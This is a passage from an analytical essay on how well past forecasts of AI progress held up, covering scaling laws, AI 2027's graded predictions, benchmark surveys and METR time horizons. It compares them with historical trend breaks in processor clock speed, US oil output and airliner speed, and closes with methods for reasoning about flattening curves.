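Cheaper chips would barely have delayed the last date. It would move to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Even in the second case, the cost of the largest model would double about every four months. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken. They expected growth to slow rather than stop. They were right about both, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported slower growth in the early 2020s than in the decade before.

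They were less successful in predicting what would follow. They thought better algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. Developers in 2018 needed one twenty-fifth as much compute as in 2012 to match AlexNet, they pointed out, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year, while compute had been growing more than tenfold a year.

Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss chart, relied on similar data in a well-known 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on both spending and the price of compute, in effect predicting the huge data centres of the following years. But she underestimated efficiency growth, the number she had said she was least certain about. She assumed 30 percent a year, while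 the retrospective puts the real figure at 200 percent, or a tripling each year. Over five years, her rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the retrospective's to a factor of 243.

According to the retrospective, the error came from the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the available improvements. Efficiency was improving much faster on harder tasks. The threefold figure is disputed, since part of the gain may come from running older inventions at larger scale, but no serious estimate for language models is close to 30 percent. Lohn and Musser therefore correctly predicted that one curve would bend, but underestimated the source of progress that would partly replace it.

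### How large should a model be?

In the 2020 scaling-law paper, Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. Companies acted on this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Nvidia and Microsoft, had 530 billion.

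Chinchilla then beat Gopher with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters, because it was trained on much more text. The consequences would have been worse at larger scale. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's equations to estimate the compute needed to train GPT-4, which had not been released. They defined it as a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters, and estimated that it would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Since training compute is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens, that would be enough to train the model on only about 370 billion tokens of text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the same compute would train a model of about 570 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens.

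| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss under the original Chinchilla formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| GPT-4 as imagined in 2022 | 17.5 trillion | 370 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.94 |
| Balanced model with the same compute | 570 billion | 11 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.82 |

The giant model would have used 66 times as much compute as Chinchilla and predicted text no better. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its loss would have been only about 0.02 lower than Chinchilla's.

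Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake to the learning rate, which sets how much each correction changes the model. Developers normally lower it gradually so that it reaches its minimum at the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, so shorter runs ended before the learning rate had come down, and their loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that matched their length. This distorted the comparison of model size with training length. Later researchers found other causes, including that Kaplan and colleagues had left some parameters out of their count, which matters a lot in very small models.

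The advice overstated the value of making models larger, so it underestimated what a given compute budget could achieve. A developer who corrected the mistake got a lower loss from the same budget, which made progress faster than the forecast implied.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027. It includes many numbers so that readers could check them. Some came from a model that extended METR's time horizons, and others were judgements. The title exaggerates the authors' confidence in the date. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the authors, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

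AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores how fast each quantity in the scenario moved in reality, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score for 2025 was about 0.65.

The individual results vary a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October, rather than in June as predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

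The time horizons are the clearest case of an extrapolated curve. The 80 percent horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace on a graph AI Futures Project had published, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model as AI Futures Project had intended it, so the extrapolation itself was nearly right. However, AI Futures Project chose this trajectory from the model's many runs after the fact, because it matched the speed of the scenario, so the 1.04 figure overstates the forecast's accuracy a little.

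The forecast of research uplift, the speed-up in AI research that comes from using AI, failed for a different reason. AI Futures Project had overestimated the uplift at the start of the scenario, and a starting value that is too high can make a forecast too early even if its growth rate is right. METR's randomized trial of early-2025 coding tools found that experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. By the end of 2025, the estimated uplift was about what the scenario had given for the end of 2024.

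The overall score of 0.65 depends on the averaging method. AI Futures Project first averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Without that step, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, was more favourable still. It found that every milestone for August 2025 had been met by the end of September and described this as "weeks, not months" behind. But the scenario was only about five months old in August, so a one-month delay implies a pace of roughly 0.8.

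In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9, with a working figure of 0.75. The set of predictions had changed, so the increase isn't good evidence that events had caught up with the forecast. AI Futures Project dropped the old benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, where the SWE-bench result had been poor, and began to score public and internal uplift separately. The largest miss was on public attention to AI, which barely changed in the survey used for the forecast. In the scenario, China was also supposed to consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, but AI Futures Project saw no sign of this.

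AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress, which was three-quarters of what it predicted, but this error is small compared with the others in this section. A forecast that AI would continue as it had in 2024 would probably have been less accurate.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored about 7 percent, and the median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent that month. On the MMLU exam questions, the forecasters expected a rise from 44 to 57.1 percent, but the actual score was 67.5 percent.

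These forecasts were judgements, although the forecasters could see past scores. Their figure for MATH would have been reasonable if models had only grown larger. Google instead trained an existing language model further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Extrapolating from a curve of scores against model size would have missed all three changes.

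The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its 2022 tournament, where it asked participants when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) and 2030 among experts. These forecasts were also judgements. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups had assigned a low probability to this happening by 2025.

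By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several such surprises, and their forecasts became more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting values below include OpenAI's o3 results, announced in December 2024, where they set a new record.

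| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
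| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents' written reasons suggest how the errors arose. The Cybench forecast was too low, and many respondents didn't extend the existing trend. They argued only that the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores in a dangerous skill. The SWE-bench forecast was too high. Some respondents predicted nearly 90 percent because they assumed that a benchmark fills up quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, but progress slowed before scores got that high.

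Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. Many multiplied the latest figure by two or three, in line with past growth, but the survey had given them OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling the correct total for December, about $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue rose 4.8-fold. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence also took the survey, and was likewise somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

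METR's original trend is the best example of a fitted curve that proved too low. In March 2025, METR published time horizons for models released since 2019 and found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend from o1's horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024 gives two doublings by February 2026, or 2 hours 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours that month, 4.5 times the projection. The trend assumed a constant doubling time over the whole period, and that assumption failed. METR had already warned that growth seemed faster in 2024, so a reader who used only the seven-month figure ignored part of its evidence.

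Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the ratio at around 20 and considers well over 100 plausible. But he thinks horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work are only a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Extending METR's curve to all software work would therefore greatly underestimate AI on easily checked tasks and overestimate it on typical work at AI companies.

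### The price of accuracy and the supply of text

Neil Thompson and colleagues projected in 2020 that deep learning would soon become too expensive to improve. They collected results from more than a thousand papers and plotted error against compute. On ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, the best systems had an error rate of 11.5 percent. According to the fitted curve, reducing it to 5 percent would cost about $100 billion.

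Nobody spent that much, and published error rates on ImageNet didn't fall to 5 percent. Thompson and colleagues were right that brute force would not achieve that. But in 2022, a Google model called CoCa reached 9 percent after about five days on 2,048 chips, which would have cost around a million dollars to rent. Their curve was based on the methods of earlier papers, whereas CoCa learned from billions of captioned images. Researchers also lost interest in the benchmark, partly because some of its answer labels are wrong. The warning held up reasonably well for ImageNet but was a poor guide to AI in general, because money and attention moved to language models.

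In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the growth of training sets with the world's stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully chosen web pages. They forecast that developers would probably exhaust this stock before 2026. Their 2024 revision estimated about 300 trillion usable tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues erred more in counting too little of the web than in their growth curve for datasets. Other researchers later found that carefully filtered web text trains models as well as hand-picked sources do, so more of the web was usable than the forecast had assumed. Developers can also train on the same text several times before the benefit fades, which further increases the usable supply.

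Companies don't publish the sizes of their latest training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of training data remains. But pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic fell sharply in 2026, so a data shortage didn't stop pretraining from improving that year. The first forecast was too pessimistic, and the period covered by the revised one won't end for several years.

### Is loss easier to predict than ability?

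The most successful forecast in this field was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses on that code. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the final loss was very close to the curve.

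Nothing comparable exists for ability over several years, but this doesn't by itself show that loss is much easier to predict, because the two kinds of forecast are made under very different conditions. OpenAI knew how much compute the run would use, kept the method fixed, and chose the test. A forecaster who predicts next year's best MATH score has to guess what every company will build.

The comparison changes when each measure is forecast under equally favourable conditions. Researchers predicted ability well in two cases where the method stayed fixed. OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of their largest reinforcement-learning run from the first, using a curve that measured correct answers to maths problems.

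Loss is hard to predict when the method changes. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which were released two years apart. Extending that trend in April 2025 would have given a loss of about 0.90 for November 2026, but the actual loss was about 0.76. This error is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Loss has the advantage of changing smoothly, because it is an average over many thousands of tokens, while success on a single task can jump or even fall. OpenAI's report includes an example called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 did far better than all of them. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Averages over many tasks avoid much of this problem, which may be why the programming forecast worked.

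Forecasts seem to be most accurate when conditions stay mostly the same between the data and the target. A loss forecast usually comes from a company predicting a training run it has already planned. Forecasts of overall progress don't have that stability, whether they use loss or test scores.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Among the cases above, forecasts of a single input tended to assume too much growth, and forecasts of ability too little. Both errors could have arisen because developers stopped multiplying compute as fast as in the 2010s and found other ways to improve their models. A forecaster who followed only the compute curve would have missed the slowdown, and one who assumed that ability depended mainly on compute would have missed the improvements from other sources.

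The direction of the error also depends on who makes the forecast. Superforecasters in 2022 were too pessimistic, and AI 2027 was too optimistic. In the 2025 survey, however, people who expected very advanced AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Forecasters also change their minds in both directions. AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November 2026, it published a further update with the headline that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many such revisions only correct an earlier failure to take the evidence seriously. He adds that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates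 can move a date dramatically. It therefore seems better to judge forecasters on quantities they predicted for a particular year than on their distant dates, which swing much more.

Several of the low forecasts failed because training models to reason improved results in mathematics, programming and long tasks at about the same time. The olympiad forecasts and METR's seven-month trend both missed this change, so they should count as closer to one surprise than two independent errors. Several forecasts could fail together again, in either direction, if another change of that size comes or if developers use up the gains from this one.

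Famous forecasts are also a poor sample, because people remember predictions that failed badly or whose success made the author's name. Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a 2021 essay about what the world would look like in 2026. Astral Codex Ten jokes that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Two of these happened sooner than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and an AI program beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The many similar essays that went wrong attracted less attention, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the ones people still quote.

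A complete list of one forecaster's predictions is more informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them a year later. Its *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partial successes and three misses among the forecasts from 2025. The publishers grade themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial successes. Most of these predictions concern events rather than points on a curve, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. To measure whether curve-fitting errs more often in one direction, someone would have to collect every published extrapolation from a given period, including the dull ones that came true.

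## What happened in other technologies when one curve flattened?

Older technologies have decades of measurements, so we can see what happened after a familiar curve stopped rising. When processor clock speeds stopped increasing, chipmakers almost immediately found another way to add computing power. US oil producers took 48 years to beat their old production record, and airliners still fly at about the speed of the early jets.

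### Processor clock speed

A processor works in time with an internal clock, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks a second. Intel's 8088 chip of 1979 ran at 0.005 GHz, and 25 years later the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz, as Gruener notes in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. Clock speed therefore doubled every 2.6 years on average.

The industry expected clock speeds to rise much further. In August 2001, the Intel executive Paul Otellini said the Pentium 4 design would eventually reach 10 GHz (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). The hardware review site AnandTech made a similar forecast in *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*. It thought 8 to 10 GHz within five years was realistic because Intel's previous design had sped up about ninefold over its life. The Pentium 4 went from 1.4 to 3.8 GHz, less than a threefold gain, and Intel abandoned its planned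 4 GHz version in October 2004 (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004, *Intel stops the clock race*). If clock speeds had kept doubling at the old rate, a PC in 2026 would run at about 1,300 GHz, whereas the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 GHz.

The obstacle was heat. The power that a chip turns into heat by switching its transistors is roughly

$$P = N a\,C V^2 f$$

where *N* is the number of transistors, *a* is the share that switch at each tick, *C* is the electrical capacitance of each one, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of transistors was about 0.7 times as long as the last. Capacitance and voltage also fell to 0.7 times their old values, the clock ran 1.4 times as fast, and twice as many transistors fitted into the same area. Multiplying the changes gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 1, so a square centimetre of chip produced no more heat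 than before.

This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At very low voltages, transistors don't switch off completely, so they leak current even when idle. If the voltage stays the same, the product is 2 × 0.7 × 1.4, so the heat from each square centimetre nearly doubles with every generation. AnandTech had expected smaller transistors and chips running at 0.85 volts by 2005. The transistors arrived roughly on time, but Pentium 4 chips still needed about 1.3 volts, which produces 2.3 times as much heat at the same clock speed.

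An early sample of Tejas, Intel's planned successor to the Pentium 4, reportedly drew 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz, compared with about 84 for a Pentium 4 at the same speed, according to TechSpot. Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004. Low demand was also a problem for Intel's planned 4 GHz Pentium. An analyst quoted in CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* thought Intel would have sold only a few thousand before its dual-core chips arrived in 2005, too few to justify the cost of testing.

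A dual-core chip contains two processors that work at the same time. If a designer lowers the voltage in proportion to the clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed. Two cores at 80 percent of the original speed use 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02, times the original power, but together do up to 1.6 times as much work. Graphics chips take this much further, with thousands of small cores. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip widely used to train AI models, runs at about half the clock speed of the last Pentium 4. It can still do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, tens of thousands of times as many as the Pentium, though at lower precision.

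Programmers lost something in the change. While clock speeds rose, an old program ran faster on every new chip without anyone rewriting it. Extra cores help only with work that a programmer can divide into parts that run simultaneously. If that is a fraction *p* of the work, then *n* cores speed up the whole program by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

With *p* = 0.8, eight cores make the program 3.3 times as fast, and adding more cores can never make it more than five times as fast. An eightfold increase in clock speed would have made the whole program eight times as fast. Total computing power kept growing, but programs that had to work one step at a time gained much less from it. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split across cores, so AI was among the fields that benefited most.

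### US oil after Hubbert's peak

The geologist M. King Hubbert made the best-known forecast of a peak in any industry. US oil output had doubled every 8.7 years from 1880 to 1930 and was still rising, more slowly, when Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, predicted that it would soon fall. His method relied on a fixed total. If *P*(*t*) is the output in year *t*, then

$$Q = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

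is all the oil that the country will ever produce. Output has to begin and end at zero, and the area under the curve can't exceed the recoverable supply. Hubbert put that supply at 150 billion barrels, of which producers had already extracted 52.5 billion. He drew the curve by hand and found that it had to peak in about 1965. With 200 billion barrels it would peak in about 1970, so a third more oil delayed the peak by only five years.

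Output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day according to Hart Energy (2018). The date matches the forecast Hubbert based on his larger estimate of the supply, which he had included in case his preferred one was too low. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) describes how annual output fell from 3.5 billion barrels in 1970 to 1.8 billion in 2008, and how admirers called Hubbert a prophet. Output then more than doubled in ten years, reaching a record 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, according to *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019) from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The 2025 figure was higher still, a record 13.7 million, and EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts slightly more for this year.

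The new oil came from dense rock such as shale, which producers learned to exploit by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. This oil's share of US output rose from 7 percent to about 51 percent in the decade after November 2008, while output from other sources stayed roughly constant, according to the EIA. Hubbert's supply estimate covered only oil that producers could extract with 1950s methods. He expected better methods to make the decline gentler, but not to reverse it.

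Hubbert noted in his own paper that oil output in Illinois had peaked twice. Output rose again because prospectors began using seismographs there in 1937 and found fields that surface geology had not revealed. The second peak was about four times as high as the first. Deming argues that once Hubbert admitted a production curve could have several peaks, a forecast from a single curve had little or no predictive value. That seems too harsh, since Hubbert got the date of the peak nearly right and output then declined for 38 years. But Deming is right that Hubbert could not tell from the early data whether the whole country would behave like Illinois.

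The long delay also matters for the idea of successive S-curves. Someone who predicted in 1971 that a new method would eventually push US oil output to a new record would have been right, but would have had to wait until 2018.

### Airliner speed

Airliner speed flattened, and no new method started it rising again. The propeller-driven Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 300 km/h, and the Boeing 707 jet, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900. The Boeing 787, which airlines began flying in 2011, also cruises at about 900. If speed had tripled again in the 22 years after the 707, airliners would have reached 2,700 km/h by 1980.

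Air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde flew passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so the limit was not purely technical. But it used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 with three or four times as many seats, its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land, and most passengers preferred slower flights with cheaper tickets.

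Other measures of air travel kept improving. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new jets in 2014 burned about 45 percent less fuel than those of 1968 to carry the same load the same distance. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. So air travel became much cheaper and safer but hardly any faster. An optimist or a pessimist could claim to have been right by choosing a measure after seeing the results.

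### Limits that weren't there

Sometimes a curve flattens because people expect it to. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen studied the components of disk drives, including the head that reads and writes data. Engineers believed that heads made from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, were close to their limit, and companies began to replace them with thin-film heads, which are made much like computer chips. IBM began switching early, in 1979. Fujitsu and Hitachi kept refining ferrite heads for years, and stored far more data per square inch with them than IBM had before it switched.

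Each company's progress with the old heads levelled off at a different point, which a shared physical limit can't explain. Christensen suggested that a technology may stop improving because managers believe it is mature and move their engineers to its replacement. To an outsider, this looks the same as reaching a physical limit. The ferrite limit was probably real, since every company eventually switched, but it was further away than many engineers had thought. Intel's engineers made the opposite mistake about clock speed, so experts can misjudge a limit in either direction.

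### How wrong are extrapolations usually?

Four famous cases can't show how often trends break. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this systematically on historical costs. They collected data on 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible past date, they estimated the trend from the previous few years, extended it, and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

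Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. A standard trend line treats a bad year as a temporary departure, after which costs return to the line. In a random walk, next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended, so every shock permanently shifts the path. If the forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes, the average squared error *τ* years ahead is proportional to

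$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further one extends it. With *m* = 5, the expression is 1.2 for one year and 30 for ten, so the typical error in the logarithm is five times as large at ten years as at one. Errors in the real data grew at about this rate, but they were larger than the simple model predicted because a good or bad year tended to continue into the next. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for this.

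They applied the adjusted formula to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. With 33 yearly changes to estimate the trend, the formula gives the following forecasts in 2013 dollars:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range | Chance of a price above $0.82 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.01 | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19–$1.28 | 14% |
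| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.29 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.18 | 5% |

The upper end of the ten-year range is about 18 times the lower end. But the chance that the price will have risen shrinks with time, because the steady downward trend eventually outweighs the shocks. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a technology will be better in ten years, but have only a rough idea of how much better.

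These ranges already allow for the kinds of trend breaks in the historical data. Farmer and Lafond found several such breaks but concluded that they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For forecasts of more than about 11 years, they found some evidence that progress was slower than the trend predicted, though they had far less data on forecasts that long.

Their selection probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. They used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, including the years they then forecast as if they had no data for them. A technology that improved for a decade and then got worse could have failed that test and been excluded. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was among the 13 technologies they excluded.

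Forecasting technological progress from effort instead of time may not be much more accurate. Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units made, while Farmer and Lafond's generalized Moore's law relates cost to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors were usually similar in direction and size. If production grows at a steady exponential rate, the two laws give nearly the same forecast. Their forecasts would differ if production stopped growing.

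### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Clock speed is the closest parallel to AI. Customers wanted computation, and a faster clock was only one way to provide it. Likewise, AI companies want capable systems, and they turned to reasoning training and inference compute while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. These replacements may also help some tasks more than others, as extra cores did. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Willison, 2024) summarizes an essay in which Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl expected inference compute to help most with problems that have clear correct answers, such as maths and programming. A model that has never learned a language's idioms can't work them out by thinking longer.

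Pretraining looks more like Christensen's ferrite heads, since losses fell sharply in 2026 after many people thought it had reached its limit. Early forecasts that AI companies would run out of text repeated Hubbert's mistake of counting too little of the supply. AI could instead follow the path of airliners, where the best systems stop improving because customers won't pay for more ability, while the price of existing ability keeps falling.

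The comparison is weaker for predicting the size and timing of future gains. Chip designers could calculate how much heat a faster clock would produce, but nobody knows the irreducible loss of text or exactly which abilities a lower loss will bring. Farmer and Lafond measured costs in dollars per unit, and even then had trouble with products such as televisions, whose quality had changed. AI ability has no natural unit. It has also grown unusually fast on some measures. METR's time horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, fell by a factor of about 2.3 each year. Technologies that improved faster in their sample also had larger random shocks, which is a reason to put even wider ranges on AI forecasts.

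AI can also help with its own development much more directly than a solar panel or an airliner can. Faster computers helped engineers design better chips, but people still did most of the research. Farmer and Lafond's model has a constant average rate of improvement, but AI's rate will keep rising if the speed-up that METR tentatively credits to AI assistance at Anthropic keeps growing.

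## What should a forecaster infer from an apparent flattening?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss was near 0.90 and had fallen by about 0.022 a year since 2022. A forecaster who could see these losses, a year before OpenAI published them, and extended the trend would have predicted about 0.88 for the end of 2026, but OpenAI had reached 0.76 by November 2026. A forecaster in May 2024 who assumed that ability follows loss would have predicted almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3, because the loss barely moved. Yet o3 scored 22 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

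Predicting the loss correctly would not have been enough to predict the score. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.022 a year would raise the score by about 8 points a year, half the pace at which the best public score rose from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But a forecaster who knew that the loss would drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would have used the same ratio to predict a gain of 50 points, and the best public score rose by only 24 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The best public models may have had losses above 0.76, which would explain some of the gap. Still, the ratio seems far too unstable to use for forecasts.

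### What has flattened, and why?

A forecaster should first establish whether the flattened curve plots loss against compute, loss against date, or test scores against date. If the horizontal axis is a date, the forecaster should then check whether the inputs kept growing.

Suppose the forecaster considers two explanations for OpenAI's flat losses equally likely: the scaling law failed, or the company stopped making its training runs larger. Two flat years would be unsurprising either way, with a probability of perhaps 90 percent if the law failed and 80 percent if the runs stopped growing. Bayes' rule gives

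$$\frac{P(\text{failed}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{paused}\mid\text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{failed})}{P(\text{paused})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{failed})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{paused})}$$

The odds go from 1 to 1.125, so the probability of a failed law rises only from 50 to 53 percent. Then the forecaster learns that the newest model used less pretraining compute than an earlier one, as Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5. If the chance of that is 80 percent under a pause and 20 percent under a failed law, the probability of a failed law drops to 22 percent. Some probability remains because a company may shrink its runs after larger ones disappoint it. The percentages are invented, but one fact about the inputs can easily change the estimate more than two years of flat results do.

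Next, the forecaster should check whether the measure is close to its maximum. A measure near its maximum can hide a speed-up as well as a slowdown. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. A single result this uncertain can't establish that progress sped up or slowed down over a few months, so Lee left open whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real.

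The forecaster also needs a method for predicting abilities from inputs, and should test it on models that were not used to build it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared two approaches this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The one-step approach predicts a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The two-step approach first predicts a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models, and then converts it into a benchmark score. A two-step forecast is easier to correct when it fails, because the forecaster can see which step went wrong.

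Pimpale and colleagues used a two-step method to predict that the best system would score 87 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because they had left out recent gains from inference compute. But the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent, so the forecast was too high. Even when a forecaster knows that a source of progress is missing, adjusting for it can make the forecast worse if another error has the opposite effect.

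### Adding up the channels

If a channel really has flattened, the effect on overall progress depends on how much that channel was contributing. Suppose four channels are each expected to add 4 points to the index next year. If one of them stops, the forecast falls from 16 points to 12. This calculation treats the channels as separate, but better base models make RL work better, so a long halt in pretraining would eventually lower the forecast by more than pretraining's own 4 points.

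The width of the forecast depends mostly on whether the channels are likely to fail together. If channel *i* has a standard deviation of *σᵢ*, and *ρᵢⱼ* is the correlation between channels *i* and *j*, then

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j$$

With a standard deviation of 2 points for each channel and normally distributed errors, this gives:

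| Correlation between channels | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that progress falls to half the forecast or less |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 points | 10% |
| 1 | 8.0 points | 16% |

Overall progress would be very unlikely to halve if the channels were independent, but a common cause makes this an ordinary risk, even though the forecast for each channel is the same.

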